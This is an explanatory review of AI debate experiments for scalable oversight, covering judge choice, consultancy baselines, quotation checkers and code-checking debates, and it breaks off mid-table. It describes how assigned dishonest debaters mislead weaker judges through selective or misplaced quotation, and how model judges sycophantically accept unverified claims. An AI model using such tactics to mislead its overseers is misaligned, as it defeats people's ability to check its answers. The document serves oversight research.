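# Judge design, training and verification aids in AI debate experiments

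## The judge's task in a debate experiment

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters, usually copies of one language model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is correct. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Debate experiments measure how often the judge decides correctly.

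Debate is meant to address a weakness in ordinary training. Developers shape language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell true answers from false ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, the training rewards a model for sounding truthful. Researchers call the search for supervision methods that still work in such cases scalable oversight. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker model that the developers trust.

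Debate relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully, so a debater should struggle to defend false claims against an equally informed opponent. This assumption may not hold. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who ran debates between people on physics problems in 2020, found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument whose faulty step neither side could locate, although both knew that the conclusion was wrong. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether truth has the advantage, and they require questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not.

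### One question under two protocols

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete debate about a story in which a character named Eddie hopes to find uranium. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. The debate is about who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, the correct one, they look for radioactive ore, find none and eat lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

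The debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, so neither sees the other's. Debater A quotes Eddie's remark that there must be uranium nearby, a line about searching for most of the morning, and a suggestion to eat the sandwiches and go home. Debater B quotes a line that places the hike near a college, then a long speech in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. So far the judge has little reason to favor either debater.

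In the replies, debater A objects that Eddie gave his explanation later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. Debater B insists that the hike doubled as a lesson and quotes more of the same speech. In the third round, A repeats that B has muddled the order of events, and B falls back on the claim that Teena is learning throughout the story. The human judge, who read the finished transcript, concluded that the isotope conversation seemed to have happened at dinner and gave answer A 85%. Eddie's speech is in the story, but B had placed it at the wrong point, and the judge learned this only because an opponent had a reason to bring it up.

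Under consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, and the experimenter arranges for that answer to be correct half the time. Suppose the consultant is assigned answer B on the same question. The judge reads Eddie's speech about isotopes but does not see any mention of dinner. The judge can ask where the conversation takes place, but the consultant chooses what to quote in reply. If the consultant is assigned answer A instead, the judge reads about uranium and sandwiches but cannot know that this consultant is honest. In another transcript from Khan and colleagues, the question was why nobody in a small town had heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The judge asked outright whether he might be an interstellar visitor, which he was. The consultant, who had to argue that the name was false, never quoted the passages about travel between the stars, and the judge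 leaned towards the wrong answer at 55%.

Experimenters use consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF because in both, a non-expert deals with a single expert whose claims they cannot check. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case, since the consultant is instructed to lie half the time, whereas a model under RLHF misleads people only where their ratings reward it and may be right far more than half the time. The even split gives the judge of a consultancy the same starting odds as the judge of a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that it also makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate to beat. They therefore added open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen, and open debate, in which one debater does the same and the other argues the opposite side.

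In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) built two tougher baselines for debate. Ensembled consultancy runs a separate consultancy for each answer and averages the judge's two verdicts. Double consultancy shows the judge both consultants' speeches together. It differs from debate only in that the consultants can't answer each other, so the difference in judge accuracy between the two estimates how much rebuttal contributes.

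### QuALITY and the hidden passage

The question about Teena comes from *QuALITY* (2021), a reading comprehension dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the texts are stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain books. Paid writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers.

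Two groups of readers then tried every question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Three to five others read the whole text without a time limit, and the gold label was the majority vote among their answers and the writer's own. The hard subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of the timed readers got wrong. "Hard" here means hard to answer by skimming. People who had time to read the full text scored 89.1% on these questions, compared with 93.5% on the whole dataset.

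A debate uses only two of the four answer options. The unhurried readers had also marked the best "distractor" among the options they rejected, and most debate experimenters set the correct answer against the option with the most such marks. The readers agreed only weakly on this choice (a median of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), so the chosen option is sometimes not the most plausible wrong answer. It still needs to be plausible enough that the dishonest debater can find something in a long story to quote in its support. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend an obvious falsehood, which reveals the correct answer to the judge and inflates accuracy.

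Khan's team also filtered the hard questions further, keeping only those on Gutenberg stories, and only if every unhurried reader had answered them correctly and called them answerable. Even careful filtering leaves some doubtful labels. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards whether the gold label was right, and estimated from the replies that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

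Michael's team kept the text from judges in response to an earlier failure. In two experiments from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues let judges look at the passage for 90 seconds, and short debates did not make those judges significantly more accurate. Michael's team suspected that the judges had learned enough from skimming to give the debaters little attention. Without the passage, a judge has to rely on the arguments and on whatever excerpts the debaters reveal. Because the stories are fiction, judges also can't use general knowledge to work out what Teena did on a hike. In 91% of the debates that Michael's team ran, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. A language model judge may already know the stories, since they are in the public domain and its developers may have trained it on them.

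### Gaps of information and of capability

Hiding a passage from the judge creates an information gap. The judge may reason as well as the debaters and lack only the text, so experimenters can use the strongest available model as judge and still be sure that it needs the debate. In a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are better at the mathematics, science or reasoning involved.

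Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should include gaps in capability, because future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and knowledge, not only in what they have read. These gaps also change the judge's work. A judge can use a quotation from a hidden story to settle a dispute about the plot, but has to follow the steps of a mathematical argument, and may also ignore the debaters and try to solve the problem alone. Capability is harder to control than access to a text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose a debater model that outranked their judge models on general benchmarks, which they acknowledge are a limited measure, and recruited people with no expertise in the topics.

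### Scoring the judge

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. In debate, experimenters usually measure it with two copies of the same model on opposite sides, so that neither side has a more skilful advocate. In consultancy, they average the judge's accuracy with consultants arguing for the correct answer and its accuracy with consultants arguing for an incorrect one. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% with the former and 0% with the latter, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing at random between two answers.

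Two baselines give the number a scale. The naive judge sees only the question and the answers. The full-text judge reads the passage and answers directly, which shows roughly the best that a judge could hope for with the debaters' information. Khan and colleagues combine the two in a measure of the share of the gap that a protocol recovers:

share of gap recovered = (protocol − naive) / (full text − naive)

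A debate judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without the naive judge's score. Suppose the naive judge scores 50%, the full-text judge 90%, and the debate judge 74%. Debate has then recovered (74 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 60%, of the gap between the naive and full-text judges. If the naive judge had scored 66%, the same 74% would mean that debate had recovered only (74 − 66) / (90 − 66), or a third, of the gap. Naive scores can be that high. In a 2023 progress update from Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported about 67% for a judge who saw only two-answer QuALITY questions.

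The measure cannot be used when no text is hidden from the judge, because there is no full-text judge to compare with. Experimenters then compare debate only with the naive judge, or record each judge's answer before and after the debate.

### The main studies

Most of the evidence on judges comes from seven studies. Five of them date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have long since replaced.

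Four of the seven experiments use only QuALITY passages that are hidden from the judge. In the Anthropic update, Radhakrishnan had versions of Claude 2 write one argument for each answer, and neither debater saw the other's argument. He trained the debater by reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts, and in some runs trained the judge alongside it to predict the gold label.

Michael and colleagues studied mainly human debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's undergraduate debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop. The researchers also ran consultancies, and repeated both protocols with GPT-4 arguing before human judges.

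Khan and colleagues used only language models as debaters, and both people and models as judges. Debates ran for three rounds. Some human judges read finished transcripts (static judging), and others asked the debaters questions between rounds (interactive judging).

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win two-turn debates against copies of itself. GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on earlier human judgements, judged the debates and provided the reward. They trained separate models for consultancy.

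Kenton and colleagues widened the range of questions to nine tasks: three with a hidden text, five without one (including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science), and one with both text and images. All the judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters. For the multiple-choice datasets, the researchers generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one rather than the most plausible wrong one.

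The two most recent studies concern judges who already have an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite debated each claim over three rounds while the judge asked questions. The team then repeated the experiment with language models prompted to imitate people with either view.

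Carro and colleagues collected decisions from 507 people and eight language models on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person judged one debate or consultancy, and gave an answer and a confidence level before and after it. Some judges decided in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in the debates and consultancies, without any privileged text.

### Choices about the judge

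These designs differ in so many respects at once that their accuracy figures are rarely comparable across studies. On the judge's side alone, an experimenter has to decide:

- who judges, whether people or language models, and how far their ability falls short of the debaters';
- what the judge can check, such as quotations that software has matched against the source;
- what instructions and worked examples a model judge receives, and in which order it reads the two sides;
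- whether to fine-tune a model judge, and whether to do so on gold labels or on human verdicts;
- how to select, train and pay human judges;
- how the judge reports confidence, and how to test whether that confidence deserves trust;
- whether the judge may question the debaters, and who decides when the debate ends;
- how many judges hear each case, and how to combine their verdicts;
- whether the verdict also serves as the debaters' reward in training, which gives them a reason to learn arguments that win without being true.

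## People and language models as judges

The choice of judge can change accuracy by ten percentage points or more, even when the questions and the debaters stay the same. In the winter of 2023–24, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo argue both sides of 47 questions about stories the judges could not read. Human judges picked the correct answer in 88% of these debates, compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo when it judged debates on the same questions.

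Part of the human lead may be unrelated to debate. Without any arguments, people scored 60% and the model 48%, so debate raised both scores by 28 points and the gap stayed at 12. The comparison is rough because the people who answered without arguments saw a separate batch of 24 questions. The human judges also had a week of training, and the researchers had dropped nine of the original 30 judges, whereas the model was only given a prompt.

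### Stronger and weaker model judges

Khan and colleagues also had several models judge the same debates. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge, followed by Claude 2.1 and then GPT-3.5-Turbo. A tournament between 20 debaters helps explain the ranking. Some debaters wrote many drafts of each argument, and a second model chose the most persuasive one. Each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither gained an advantage from defending the correct answer.

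In one match, a GPT-4-Turbo debater with 32 drafts to choose from met a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater with eight. The stronger debater won 82% of the verdicts when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 75% when Claude 2.1 judged and 70% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. When two nearly equal versions of GPT-4-Turbo met, all three judges split their verdicts almost evenly. The weaker judges responded less to the difference between good and bad arguments. This lowers their accuracy, because the debaters in this tournament argued better for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

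GPT-4-Turbo may have judged well partly because it had also chosen the drafts, which would then match its own preferences. Accuracy fell when the researchers used a different model to choose them. But GPT-4-Turbo was also the best judge of debaters who wrote only one draft, so choosing the drafts probably doesn't fully explain its accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues compared four judges in 2024: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the debater, so the judges ranged from much weaker than the debaters to equally strong. Judges that could not see the source text did better with debate than when they answered alone. When nothing was hidden, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from the debate. Carro and colleagues interpret these results as showing that debate could even lower accuracy if the judge was far weaker than the debaters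 or was the same model as them.

To put numbers on the relation between a judge's general ability and its success, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated debate as a game that the judge wins by choosing the correct answer. They gave every model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, on the Elo scale used in chess. The two ratings predict how often the judge will be right:

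probability of a correct verdict = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

Here J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters' rating. The judge should be right 50% of the time if the ratings are equal, and 64% of the time if the judge is 100 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard they used as a rough measure of general ability. Their theory predicts that ratings stay flat for models too weak to do the task, rise with general ability for models in the middle, and flatten again once extra ability no longer helps. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed level. The results were much the same on QuALITY and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, judges' and debaters' ratings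 were both mostly flat.

The flat line for debaters is expected, since a more persuasive model strengthens the false side of a debate as well as the true one. The rising line for judges is harder to interpret. Judges see the same information as debaters on TruthfulQA, so a stronger model may do better simply because it already knows the answer. The upward slope also doesn't help a judge much weaker than the debaters. Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% when the debaters are 400 points ahead in general ability, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That estimate already allows for the best number of intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one.

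### Judges who start with an opinion

Carro and colleagues wrote ten questions on each of their ten topics, so that a judge's general opinion about a topic would point to one of the two answers.

One topic was supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether they believed people had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. In the true account, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. In the false one, it funded exploratory research and changed course after concluding that such flights were not viable. Someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never worked would tend to believe the false account. Participants then read three rounds of debate, with each debater limited to 100 words a round, and chose again.

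The 507 participants were split across five versions of the experiment, and the main result for single judges comes from 92 of them. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 were right (41.3%), and afterwards 53 were (57.6%). The p-value, the probability of a shift at least this large if debate had no effect, was .028 after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy did not rise in consultancy, where 41 of 80 people were right before and 39 after (51.3% and 48.8%, p = 1.0).

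The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It therefore helps to separate people who began with the right answer from those who began with the wrong one. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it after a debate and 41% after a consultancy, so debate was no better at correcting wrong answers. Debate did better among people who began with the right answer, only 11% of whom abandoned it after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy.

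After the debate, people were still not far above chance, and those who began with a false belief about the topic were right only 44% of the time. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4% on the second question, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate, but the 58.4% did not differ significantly from chance.

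Carro and colleagues asked eight language models released in 2024 and 2025 to judge the same debates. The table shows how often each kind of judge was right when the researchers did not prompt the models to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
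| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only two models changed significantly. GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma 3 4B got much worse. Claude Sonnet 4's decline is suggestive but misses the usual .05 threshold for significance. People gained more from debate than any model did, but seven of the eight models were still right more often than people at the end. Claude Sonnet 4 was still 21 points more accurate than people after its decline.

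### Models that imitate people

In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people were right about 63.2% of claims before a debate and 70.1% after it. Models without special instructions were right about 69.8% after a debate. Models with personas, which described a person's demographic background and beliefs about the disease, reached 78.5%.

The gain of almost nine points from adding a persona is odd, since a persona contains no medical evidence and may describe someone who distrusts the scientific consensus. It suggests that a model's accuracy depends on both what it knows and how the prompt leads it to use that knowledge and the arguments. The gain does not show that the models reasoned like the people they imitated, because models that faithfully copied those people's errors should have scored about 70%.

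Carro and colleagues also prompted models to hold beliefs, with half the judgements starting from a true view of the topic and half from a false one. Their judges did far worse than the personas, with the five larger models finishing between 51% and 61%. The two teams used different prompts and questions, and Carro's team suggests that one set of prompts may have overridden the models' knowledge more strongly than the other. A persona judge's score is therefore a poor guide to how well people would judge.

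### Why people and models differ

Prior knowledge explains much of the contrast between the studies. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model scored 48% before it read any arguments, so it had no useful memory of the hidden stories, and people outperformed it in debate. Carro and colleagues wrote questions about real events and technologies that were probably in the models' training data. Most models outperformed people on these questions, and prior knowledge can explain their high scores. It does not explain why people did better than the model on the hidden stories.

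High starting scores also limit how much a judge can gain. Gemini 3 Flash began at 92.9%, so it could not have matched the 16-point human improvement. The percentage drop in mistakes is a fairer comparison. The number of wrong answers fell from 54 to 39 among people, or by 28%, and from 30 to 19 for GPT-5.2, or by 37%. By this measure, GPT-5.2 benefited at least as much as people did. But a high starting score can only make a gain smaller, so it cannot explain why Gemma 3 4B got worse.

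The belief prompts offer a partial test because they lowered the larger models' accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%, which left room for improvement. GPT-4o then rose from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = .022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < .001). The other three models hardly changed on average. In GPT-5.2's case, two opposite shifts largely cancelled out, as judges with a true belief rose from 86.4% to 99.5% and judges with a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

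The prompt told judges to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps a false belief may be failing to respond to the evidence, or it may just be playing its assigned role. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their design can separate a judge's prior belief from its conclusion after the debate, but it cannot give a model the genuine ignorance of a person who has never heard of the topic.

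Another possibility is that models are bad at weighing arguments. Experiments that hide the story from the judge are more useful for testing this, since they largely rule out knowledge as an explanation and leave plenty of room for improvement. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so poor reading comprehension does not explain its 76% in debate. Human judges, by contrast, seldom reasoned badly. When Khan and colleagues examined the debates that people had judged wrongly, they found that the honest debater had chosen poor evidence in 67% of them, the judge had been inattentive in 25%, and the judge had used invalid logic in only 2%.

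Claude 2 gained nothing from judging debates between GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge questions, which Khan and colleagues blamed on weak deliberation. Kenton and colleagues propose a different cause, that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task because developers train models mainly to answer questions directly. If they are right, practice at judging should help even if the model's general reasoning does not improve. Comparing people with models that have not been trained to judge cannot show which explanation is correct.

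Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 might have been too close to the debater model, Claude Opus 4.5, to learn from it, and the small open models too weak to follow it. The results give this explanation little support, because the researchers did not vary the gap while holding the kind of judge fixed. GPT-5.2 improved even though it is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, and people improved even though they presumably know far less about these topics than the debaters.

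People and models may also respond to different kinds of rhetoric. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 and one on GPT-3.5. Model judges had rated the Claude debater 139 Elo points higher, but human judges were about equally accurate with either. The qualities that impressed the model judges seem to have mattered less to people. Most designs cannot distinguish susceptibility to rhetoric from weak deliberation, because a judge who falls for a confident tone gives the same wrong verdict as one who misses a flaw.

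Changing the order of the arguments comes closer to isolating superficial influences, because the content stays the same. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when it read the correct side first and 42.4% when it read it second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Llama's starting score was 74.4%, so it improved in one order and fell below chance in the other. Its overall decline is therefore weak evidence of whether it could follow the arguments. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in the trials with belief prompts, so its decline, if it is real, probably has another cause.

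## Checking quotations and other evidence for the judge

A judge who cannot read the story cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one, so experimenters who hide the source usually have software compare each quotation with the text and mark the result for the judge. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges in late 2023, 81% of the 16 who replied said they mostly relied on quotations to reach a decision.

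### How a quotation checker works

In the system Khan's team built, a debater puts tags around each passage it quotes. Software removes punctuation and converts capitals to lowercase in both the passage and the whole story, then searches the story for an exact match. It marks the passage as verified if it finds a match and as unverified if it doesn't. Model judges see the mark as a new pair of tags around the passage, while human judges see verified quotations highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow.

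The table shows what the software would do with five ways of quoting this invented sentence: "I looked in the cellar," said Anna, "but I never found the map."

| The debater writes | Tagged? | Result of the search | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| I looked in the cellar, said Anna | Yes | Match, once punctuation and capitals are gone | Verified |
| I looked in the cellar and found the map | Yes | No match | Unverified |
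| I looked in the cellar | No, only ordinary quotation marks | The software does not search | None |
| I looked in the cellar ... never found the map | Yes | No match, because the words in between are missing | Unverified |
| found the map | Yes | Match | Verified |

Khan's team told judges to trust only verified quotations, so judges should ignore words in ordinary quotation marks even when they are accurate. Kenton and colleagues used the same marks for reading comprehension and stated that rule explicitly in the judge's instructions. Because the search looks for an exact match, it marks a quotation as unverified when an honest debater shortens it with an ellipsis. It also marks "found the map" as verified when a debater has cut those words from a sentence that means the opposite.

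The checker also affects what debaters write. Their instructions describe it and encourage them to point out when an opponent offers no direct quotations. When a debater produced many drafts of an argument, the software marked the quotations in each draft before a second model scored it for persuasiveness. An invented quotation could therefore count against a draft before the judge saw it. In the tournament between 20 debaters, those based on GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotations, while weaker debaters invented more of theirs. Khan and colleagues think this is probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo was more persuasive.

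### Strictness, length and order

Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiments at Anthropic used a similar check, searching for the passage with a fairly strict text pattern. A debater who miscopied a word got the same unverified mark as one who made up a whole sentence. Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much a debater could quote, so in principle a debater could have shown the judge the entire hidden story. The amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training, so Radhakrishnan did not need to add a penalty.

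Michael and colleagues limited each debater to 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be verified quotation, and gave consultants twice as much of both. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. The team chose these limits through pilot debates, where debaters often left longer limits unused and found it hard to make a complete argument within shorter ones.

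Their judges also had a panel beside the transcript that listed every quotation in the order it appears in the story. Neither debater chose to reveal this order, and it can show which of them has rearranged the plot when they disagree about sequence, such as whether Eddie explained isotopes on the hike or at dinner. The three teams did not test their designs against one another, so it is unclear how much the limit, the ordering or the strictness of the match changes a judge's accuracy.

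### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues ran three versions of both debate and consultancy to find out how much quotations contribute. In the first, debaters and consultants could only quote; in the second, they could only argue in their own words; and in the third, they could do both, as in the main experiments. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, and the debaters and consultants submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

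Under both protocols, the judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments and most accurate when it saw only quotations. It did much better with quotations alone than with the usual mixture, so the debaters' own prose made this judge's verdicts worse. Khan's team explains that a debater with the wrong answer can lie freely in prose but can quote only what the story contains. They kept the prose in their main experiments because people find it more natural to read.

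This result comes from a single model acting as judge. People might struggle with bare quotations, since they would have to work out why each one mattered. The experiment also doesn't isolate the checker's effect, because a debater who cannot quote loses both the evidence and the checker's marks. Arguments without quotations lowered accuracy in both consultancy and debate, so the result gives no reason to think quotations explain debate's lead over consultancy.

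A test of the judge's instructions comes closer to isolating the effect of the verification tags. Khan's team took debates on 150 questions and changed only the tags, either deleting them or relabelling verified quotations as unverified. They changed the correct debater's tags in some versions and the incorrect debater's in others. With their first prompt, accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater's tags they changed, because the judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The team considers this a form of sycophancy, in which the model accepts what a debater tells it despite instructions not to.

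They then rewrote the prompt to explain the marks more explicitly and added advice for the judge's reasoning. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotations were marked unverified and low when the correct debater's were.

The drop in accuracy shows that following the marks can do harm. The correct debater's quotations were still accurate, and only the label was false. A judge who follows the marks will penalise an honest debater for any mistake the checker makes, including rejecting a quotation over a miscopied word. Strict matching did little harm when the judge ignored the marks, but it can make an honest debater lose when the judge follows them.

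More verified text does not necessarily produce better verdicts. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants supplied more new quotation per round than a pair of human debaters (402 characters compared with 362), and they revealed more of the story over a whole session (5.8% compared with 3.5%). Yet judges were right 74% of the time in consultancy and 84% in debate. The researchers attribute this to a debater's claim gaining credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so the judge needs less direct evidence.

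The same rules helped much less when GPT-4 argued. Its debates contained only 127 characters of new quotation per round, and 35% of its quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% among human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of the GPT-4 debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even when a checker guarantees that evidence is genuine, the judge still depends on the debaters to find it.

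### What a match does not establish

A verified mark means only that the quoted words appear in the source in the same order. It does not show what came before or after them. In the uranium story, a debater quoted a genuine speech about isotopes but placed it on the hike instead of at dinner. A match also does not show how to interpret the words, because the software will verify them even if the character speaking may be lying, joking or wrong.

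Selective quotation causes more trouble, because a debater can mislead the judge with quotations that are all accurate and fairly interpreted. The judge cannot learn from any mark on those quotations whether other lines in the story contradict them. In a debate, the opponent can supply the contrary passage. In a consultancy, if no such passage appears, the judge cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding one or the story contains none.

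*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) extends this concern to debates that the judge decides correctly. Even if the verdict is right and every report is accurate, the judge may adopt an interpretation of the evidence that a debater chose for its own purposes. Measuring judge accuracy would not reveal this, because accuracy depends only on the final answer.

### Evidence in wrong verdicts

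Two teams reviewed the verdicts their human judges got wrong and recorded what contributed to each mistake. A mistake could have several causes, so the percentages in a column do not add up to 100.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Khan and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Michael and colleagues, debate | Michael and colleagues, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used evidence poorly | 67% | 13% | 46% | 20% |
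| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% | – | 52% |
| Correct answer hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% | no such category | no such category |
| Correct answer only implicit in the story | 14% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Judge missed or misread something | 25% | 11% | 38% | 20% |

Neither team has a category for judges deceived by an invented quotation, which suggests the checkers handled the problem they were designed for. Most of the remaining problems in debate came from the honest side. Khan's team often found that the honest debater had not used a passage in the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Other debaters wasted later rounds repeating quotations the judge had already seen.

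Both teams find this encouraging, since a more skilful debater should find the missing passage. But a more skilful dishonest debater should also find better passages for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a dishonest debater's missed opportunities are hard to identify, because the analyst would have to invent a better deception and guess whether the judge would believe it. The percentages are also imprecise because the samples are small. Michael's team had about 25 wrong verdicts under each protocol, and Khan's had roughly 60 in debate and 100 in consultancy.

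In 26% of wrong debate verdicts, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations, and better debaters may not fix these errors. A question about a character's attitude can depend on dozens of small remarks, none of which proves much alone. If an answer depends on something never happening, there is no sentence to quote. In such cases, the debater with the wrong answer may have more to quote, and a judge who has learned to trust only verified quotations will tend to favour that debater.

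### Cited sources and web searches

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the debaters can offer verified evidence. They write that without such evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true. They expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Michael and colleagues suggest interpreters (programs that run code) for debates about software and links to web pages for open-ended questions.

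Citations are the nearest equivalent to quotations in debates about the real world. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, both debaters and consultants had reference sources to cite. Human judges' accuracy rose after debate but fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The consultancies show that citations alone give judges little protection against a misleading consultant. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the share of correct judgements fell from 61% at the start to 37% at the end. Only about half of the judges who began these consultancies with the right answer kept it. A citation shows where a claim comes from, but the judge still has to check whether the source supports it and whether other sources disagree. Since both protocols included references, the experiment cannot show how much the references contributed.

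Judges can also leave a tool unused. In two small pilots from 2024, five people who could not program judged which of two outputs a short function would produce, with language models advising them through debate or consultancy. The judges could use an ordinary search engine, but on average they visited fewer than one website per session. In the second pilot, the experimenters gave the models a record of each step the function took, but altered the record for the side arguing for the wrong output so that it supported that output. A judge with a verified copy of the record could have rejected the altered one.

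The pilots are not a fair test of debate or search. On easy functions, the models argued for the wrong output too badly to fool anyone, and on hard ones, both sides made too many mistakes.

### Checking code and logic by hand

In programming and logic tasks, the judge can see the whole problem, so it checks a proposed answer by working through it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid.

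One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The format is looser than ordinary debate because the critic may side with the proposer. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution alone.

The experimenters knew which solutions were correct because they ran the programs on test cases and compared the grids with the recorded answers. The judges had only the text and had to trace the code themselves. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the same experiments, describes how this worked.

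One problem asked for a tree with a given number of points n and a given total s. In a tree, every point except the root hangs from another point. Each point's count is the number of points at or below it, and the total is the sum of these counts. The total is smallest when all the other points hang directly from the root. The root's count is then n and each of the other n − 1 points has a count of 1, so the total is 2n − 1.

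The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs supplied with the problem and one trivial case, found no fault and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum total and supplied a request that would break the program. The judge worked out the minimum itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program accepts this request because 3 is not less than 3, even though the smallest possible total is 5. The judge reversed its verdict.

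In another case, the judge received an equally good objection and dismissed it with high confidence. The proposer's program worked for every n from 1 upwards but failed at n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge's table of checks included n = 0, but that row described a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. The program would have skipped its main loop and printed 4.

### Do judges check what the critic tells them?

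Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had done its own checking. The table combines these rates with the accuracy figures they added when discussing the online account, which they revised in June 2026.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Accuracy, debate minus consultancy |
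|---|---|---|---|---|---|
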